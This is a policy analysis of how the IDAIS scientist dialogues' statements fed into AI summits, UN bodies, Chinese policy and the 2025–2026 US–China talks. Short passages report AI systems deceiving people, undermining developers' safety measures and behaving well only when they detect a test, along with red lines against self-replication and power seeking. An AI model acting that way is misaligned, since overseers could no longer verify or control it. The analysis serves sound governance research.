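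In a commentary on the renewed US–China government dialogue, Tsinghua CISS, which runs the Chinese side of the Brookings track II meetings, recommends organising the discussion around the International AI Safety Report's three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. If IDAIS has influenced those talks, it may have done so partly through the report, but nobody could separate IDAIS's contribution to the report from that of the other experts.

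### The Paris summit

The third government summit took place in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Signatories Bengio, Prud'homme, Zeng, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Robert Trager of Oxford had already helped write *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo for decision-makers with thirty contributors. The memo recommended that the summits keep advanced AI as their core subject and put wider topics on a separate track. It also noted that France had added themes such as the future of work and culture, and warned that the series' focus could drift. People who had organised earlier summits took part in a workshop for the memo, so these scientists had access to officials without going through IDAIS.

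France kept its broad agenda. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They added no red lines, thresholds or new duties for developers. By the standard of the Venice proposals, the Paris statement was a step backwards from Seoul, where ministers had at least agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

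The United States and Britain, the two countries that had done most to build government safety institutes, refused to sign even this. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China, which had stayed out of the ministers' statement in Seoul, signed this time.

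Bengio presented his report at the summit and said afterwards that the leaders had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously. He and Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister, had also appeared together on a panel. She argued that open models are safer because more people can find their flaws, while he worried about what criminals could do with them. They disagreed on this even though both had signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

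At the Paris summit, China also introduced a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment published a study of the new body in June 2025. The following month, an official from China's planning agency confirmed that several institutions had founded it with government support, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Five months before the Paris summit, the Venice signatories had asked states to support such institutes. By then, though, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had one, and China had an obvious interest in being included in their meetings.

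### The Shanghai statement and China's action plan

The scientists met again in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. They warned that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their developers' safety measures, whereas they had previously written about loss of control mostly as a future danger. They cited experiments in which AI systems had deceived people, and made three demands.

Developers would have to test their models rigorously, let people attack them in search of flaws, and monitor them before and after release. Governments would agree on "global verifiable red lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers would work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished model.

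The Beijing list included both forbidden actions and forbidden abilities, while the Shanghai signatories emphasised behaviour. Inspectors can observe behaviour directly, which should make such red lines easier to verify. But a deceptive system may behave well whenever it detects a test, so behavioural red lines depend on solving the problem of deception that the statement describes. That may be why the signatories also asked for safer designs.

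IDAIS reports that the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, again without naming them. Hinton had other meetings that week. He and Yao met Chen Jining, according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement. Chen is Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts of these meetings mention AI safety only in general terms, without identifying the risks discussed.

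On 26 July, the day after the dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference. He called for an urgent global consensus on balancing development and security, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Its drafters must have finished most of it before the scientists signed the Shanghai statement.

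The Venice statement is a more plausible source, since it had been public for ten months. Concordia AI's summary of the plan includes emergency responses to AI risks, sharing information about threats, and safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signatories had asked for similar measures, including contingency plans, incident reporting and mutual recognition of safety frameworks. However, governments use the same tools for aviation, medicines and cybersecurity, and the statement's more distinctive ideas, red lines and safety cases, do not appear in the summary. The plan came out in the name of the conference rather than the central government, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

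Li's remark that AI should be an international public good is poor evidence of the Venice statement's influence, though it sounds much like the statement's title. The scientists had applied the phrase to AI *safety*, whereas Li meant AI itself and stressed help for developing countries. According to Concordia AI, his main messages were also very similar to those of his speech a year earlier, two months before Venice.

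Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, were closer to practical policy because they work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. During the conference, CAICT helped publish a new version of its voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. The companies now promised to assess the risk of misuse in high-risk settings and to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, and the number of companies that had signed rose from 17 to 22. Wei and Hu could have carried ideas between IDAIS and the CAICT commitments. But CAICT had issued the first version in December 2024, before the Shanghai statement, and the new version does not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent, which is the subject on which the IDAIS statements are most specific.

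### Red lines at the United Nations

The phrase "red lines" spread further than any other part of the statements. Within a year of the Ditchley meeting, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quoted the meeting's demand for red lines. The Shanghai signatories later added that the lines should be verifiable.

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it at the launch, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, and the number later passed 300.

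The campaign's organisers list IDAIS's Beijing statement among the precedents for their call, and say that senior Chinese and American scientists have reached a consensus on banning AI that replicates or greatly improves itself without human permission. Their example for weapons of mass destruction also closely follows the Beijing text, including its reference to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

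But they also credit many other sources, including UNESCO's 2021 ethics recommendation, the EU's AI Act and the companies' promises in Seoul. They cite guidelines from 2018, rather than Ditchley, for the idea of shutting down a system that people can no longer control. The campaign is also not fully independent of the dialogues. All four IDAIS founders signed it, as did Hinton, Hadfield, Zeng, Xue and Robinson. One of its organisers, Mark Nitzberg, is executive director of the research centre that Russell founded.

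The campaign therefore shows that IDAIS influenced other advocates, who took its ideas to diplomats. These advocates report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries in roughly the first six months after the launch. The United States was unreceptive. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

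### Zhang's claim about Chinese policy

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the dialogues' founders, makes the boldest claim for their influence. In the organisers' press release about Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he calls the statements a "critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in writing policies and regulations. Zhang is well connected and may know of drafts or private conversations that outsiders do not. But he names no policy, and the press release was publicity for his own project.

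One Chinese text fits the claim fairly well. On 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate and seek power. The Beijing list of red lines had included replication and power seeking six months earlier, and Zhang may have known that the framework was coming. However, OpenAI's work on GPT-4 had covered the same behaviours, so the committee had at least one other prominent source.

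The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, provides a more explicit link. Its researchers argue that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Their paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) cites IDAIS as the source of its five red lines. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's planning agency, praised the 45-degree idea as a leading Chinese example of work on safety. This is the clearest documented route from a dialogue to a Chinese official, but it is indirect. The citation is in a research paper, two of the paper's authors had signed the Venice statement, and Huo praised the laboratory's principle rather than the red lines.

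Chinese leaders also hear about these risks from scientists outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference that self-improving AI systems could escape human control. He signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. If the leadership shares the signatories' concerns, Zheng is at least as likely a source of them as the dialogues are.

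Whether China's government shares these concerns is disputed. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2026 discussion on a Stanford University site, doubt that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers do. They point to an essay in the party's main theoretical journal, where "human control" seems to include preserving human judgement and power as AI spreads through society. A Chinese official could endorse human control in the same words as Bengio and mean something much broader. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* adds that Beijing may suspect safety agreements are a covert way to contain China, and that it hesitates to accept the transparency that arms control requires. If so, verification, the basis of the Venice proposals, would be the part China found hardest to accept. Officials can consult a statement without adopting its aims, so these doubts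 do not refute Zhang, but they are a reason not to treat the Chinese signatories as spokespeople for their government.

### The ITU's footnote

The other prominent claim comes from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that track II statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing "have informed" later negotiations between governments. On its face this is attribution, the strongest kind of evidence, because a UN agency names IDAIS as an influence.

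The footnote for this claim cites Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. The lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. His involvement matters more because the paper contains no evidence of influence. It compares more than forty American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects on which the two countries already agreed, then recommends topics for future talks, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and technical standards for reliability.

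A later version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 documents but leaves out international declarations, where an effect on negotiations would be easiest to find. It mentions IDAIS only as background. It does note that unofficial dialogues multiplied in the same period that the two governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and began talks on AI. The ITU's writers may have taken this as a sign that one had led to the other. They do not name the negotiations they meant, so readers cannot check the claim with the officials who took part.

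## 2026: the London statement, the new UN bodies and the Trump–Xi talks

In Shanghai, the scientists had worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control. Nine months later, they met at the Royal Society in London, and their statement of 17–19 April 2026 deals with the use of AI by "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals, for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Tsinghua AIR posted the statement on 27 May in English and in an official Chinese translation.

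The signatories argued that AI lets weak attackers do what once took specialists, and lets strong ones do more damage. They considered the danger most urgent in cyberspace. Shutting down a hospital, a water supply or a power grid used to require a well-resourced organisation. By April 2026 some AI systems could do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

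They expected the same pattern to emerge more slowly in biology. Within two years, AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Practical work was harder to pass on, and as of mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with only some laboratory steps.

The statement's most striking claim is that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The signatories thought some damage was already likely. This forecast is much more specific than the Ditchley warning about "the coming decades". But the signatories did not list the capabilities or explain how to measure access to them, so people may still disagree in 2027 about whether the forecast came true.

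### Why the subject changed

The scientists seem no less worried about loss of control than before. At the end of the London statement, they describe it as a later danger and say the trouble in cyberspace should serve as a warning. Bengio raised it again at a meeting at UN headquarters in September. If AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), he considered it "almost certain" that some systems would get through human defences, according to a Manila Times report, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026).

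Recent events probably explain more. On 7 April, ten days before the meeting, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The London signatories describe abilities very similar to those that worried Anthropic.

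The new subject also suits a dialogue between rivals, because no government wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, whereas it is disputed whether China's leaders fear misaligned AI. The statement keeps to this common ground by leaving out attacks by governments themselves. Its English and Chinese versions also define non-state actors differently. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese version refers to people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking group that works for a government could count as a non-state actor in the English version but not in the Chinese one, and diplomats would have to settle this before they could agree on whom to stop.

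### What the London signatories wanted

- **Testing before release.** Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. A "legal compact" would set these rules, since the signatories did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone.
- **Access controls.** Vetted defenders would get new models early so that they could fix software flaws before a wider release. Developers would use measures such as identity checks to control access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Until better defences exist, only vetted users would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data.
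- **Shared threat information.** Governments and companies would exchange signs of AI-enabled attacks, and leading AI countries would do so with each other.
- **DNA screening.** Suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material would have to screen orders, under rules that governments coordinate internationally.
- **National testing capacity.** Each leading AI country would learn to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities itself. Its authorities would get early access to models that might be biologically dangerous.

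Delays matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and developers cannot recall the copies. The signatories also wanted developers to remove dangerous biological information from these models' training data, though they admitted that this would help only temporarily.

The London statement says the United States and China have "a particular responsibility for coordination", but it asks less of them than earlier statements did. It does not list red lines, propose an international body with enforcement powers or set a fixed share of research budgets for safety. A government could begin most of the proposed work at home. The term "legal compact" is also vague, since it could mean a contract between a government and a company or a treaty between states.

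IDAIS's accounts of the previous three meetings mention presentations to officials or policymakers. Tsinghua AIR's account of London does not, and neither does *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a report by Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS. Participants may have briefed governments privately, but there is less evidence of contact with officials for London than for Beijing, Venice or Shanghai.

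### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN now has two bodies for AI, both with short mandates from the General Assembly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year term. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, after which its mandate ends unless governments renew it. The UN advisory body had recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in 2024, so their creation can be explained without IDAIS.

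The clearest personal link is Bengio, who signed the London statement and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa. Both had backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, but they declined to make policy recommendations in the panel's first report. According to Brookings, they thought recommendations would have politicised the evidence. The panel has therefore not endorsed red lines.

Some of its findings support the dialogues' concerns. The panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while methods for reliably controlling them lagged behind. It also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which helps explain why the London signatories singled out these two countries. But the report also covers the economy, human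 rights, culture and child safety.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Geneva dialogue by calling for a global system to govern AI. Brookings' summary of his speech lists controls on autonomous weapons, a child safety pledge, access for developing countries and renewable energy for data centres. The weapons controls are the closest of these to a red line, but Guterres had campaigned for them long before the scientists first met at Ditchley. The summary doesn't mention general red lines for AI or list human rights as a priority. The diplomats who co-chaired the dialogue did stress human rights, and they wanted practical measures, not only new declarations.

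The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions and also revealed an obstacle for the scientists. Most groups put safety first, but governments gave priority to building up their own AI capacity. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

At a closed discussion that Brookings helped organise later in July, participants thought agreement on AI's risks was growing across international forums. They partly credited the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, both of which cover biological risks and cyberattacks. If the participants were right, Bengio may have spread these concerns more effectively through his official jobs than through IDAIS.

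IDAIS may also have had a route into the Geneva meetings through China's CAICT, which employs two Shanghai signatories. At a UN technology summit the same week, CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their tools for testing AI models. The London signatories also wanted more testing, but they asked each leading country to build its own capacity and to concentrate on cyber and biological dangers, whereas CAICT's proposal covered testing in general.

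### The summits in New Delhi and Shanghai

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 came two months before the London meeting, so only the earlier statements could have influenced it.

The World AI Conference took place in Shanghai on 17–20 July, after the London statement. China's planning agency released an action plan there covering eight areas of cooperation, including security governance. The main result was that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to innovate together. China's partners come mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times, so the organisation does little to advance the coordination with Washington that the London signatories wanted.

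The United States was building its own group of countries. At a summit in Washington in June, it and 34 others signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The US and Chinese governments had not held official talks on AI since their Geneva meeting in May 2024, under Biden. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced the agreement at a press briefing on 19 May.

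US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two sides would draw up a protocol of best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He was describing what the talks would cover, and the two governments had not yet agreed on a protocol.

ChinaTalk noted that few details had emerged by the time of the next summit. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, economic officials from both countries met in New York. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* in Hürriyet Daily News.

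The September visit produced the firmest result of the year because both governments put their commitments in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article, quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Under them, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump prefers that name for AI in general. The White House text promised that the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese text promised it for November itself. The quoted passages do not define an incident or specify what either side must report.

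Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

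Other accounts of Shenzhen report agreements that the Chinese account does not mention. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on guardrails but does not specify any. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account also does not say whether the AI dialogue had held its November session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

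### How the talks compare with the London demands

| London demand | Closest result of the US–China talks | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Treat non-state attackers as a common threat | Talks about AI's risks and benefits | Written, without naming non-state actors |
| Share signs of AI-enabled attacks | A channel for AI incidents | Written, without details |
| Restrict access to dangerous models | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Bessent's remark in May |
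| Test before release under a legal compact | None announced | – |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | None announced | – |

Bessent's remark about non-state actors, made about a month after the London meeting, is the closest match to the London statement because it concerned the same danger. But he made it before Tsinghua AIR posted the statement, and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos had already given both governments a reason to worry. Geopolitechs had earlier published an article on whether the model was restarting the US–China dialogue. The scientists and the officials may well have been reacting to the same event.

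The incident channel is weaker evidence that the London statement itself had an influence, because the Venice signatories had already asked for incident reporting in 2024 and rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, so the AI channel fits a wider effort to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. The channel could also be much narrower than what the scientists wanted, since a government can report an accident after it happens without sharing the signs that would help another country stop an attack.

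The London statement had even less influence on what the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen. Xi had called for human control of AI in his 2023 initiative, and the statement does not discuss who should make military decisions.

The United States also did not adopt the London approach to testing at home. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing, according to Brookings. It does direct the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that helps companies find and fix software flaws, which resembles the London proposals on sharing vulnerabilities. But Trump signed the order six days after Tsinghua AIR posted the statement, so the published text had little time to influence it.

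The governments' May, September and November announcements do not mention IDAIS in their passages on AI. The ITU's 2025 claim of influence was about the Ditchley and Beijing dialogues, so it cannot be used to attribute influence to the London statement.

Others had also been arguing for talks. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the two governments to resume talks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua track II channel, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, points to the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI in her *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

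Each government also had its own interests. Bessent said in May that China was "substantially behind" but advanced enough to be worth talking to. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Either explanation could be true even if no scientist had changed an official's mind.

The competition also limits how far the two countries can cooperate against a common threat. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the summit, Bessent argued that America's best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models was for its own laboratories to stay ahead.
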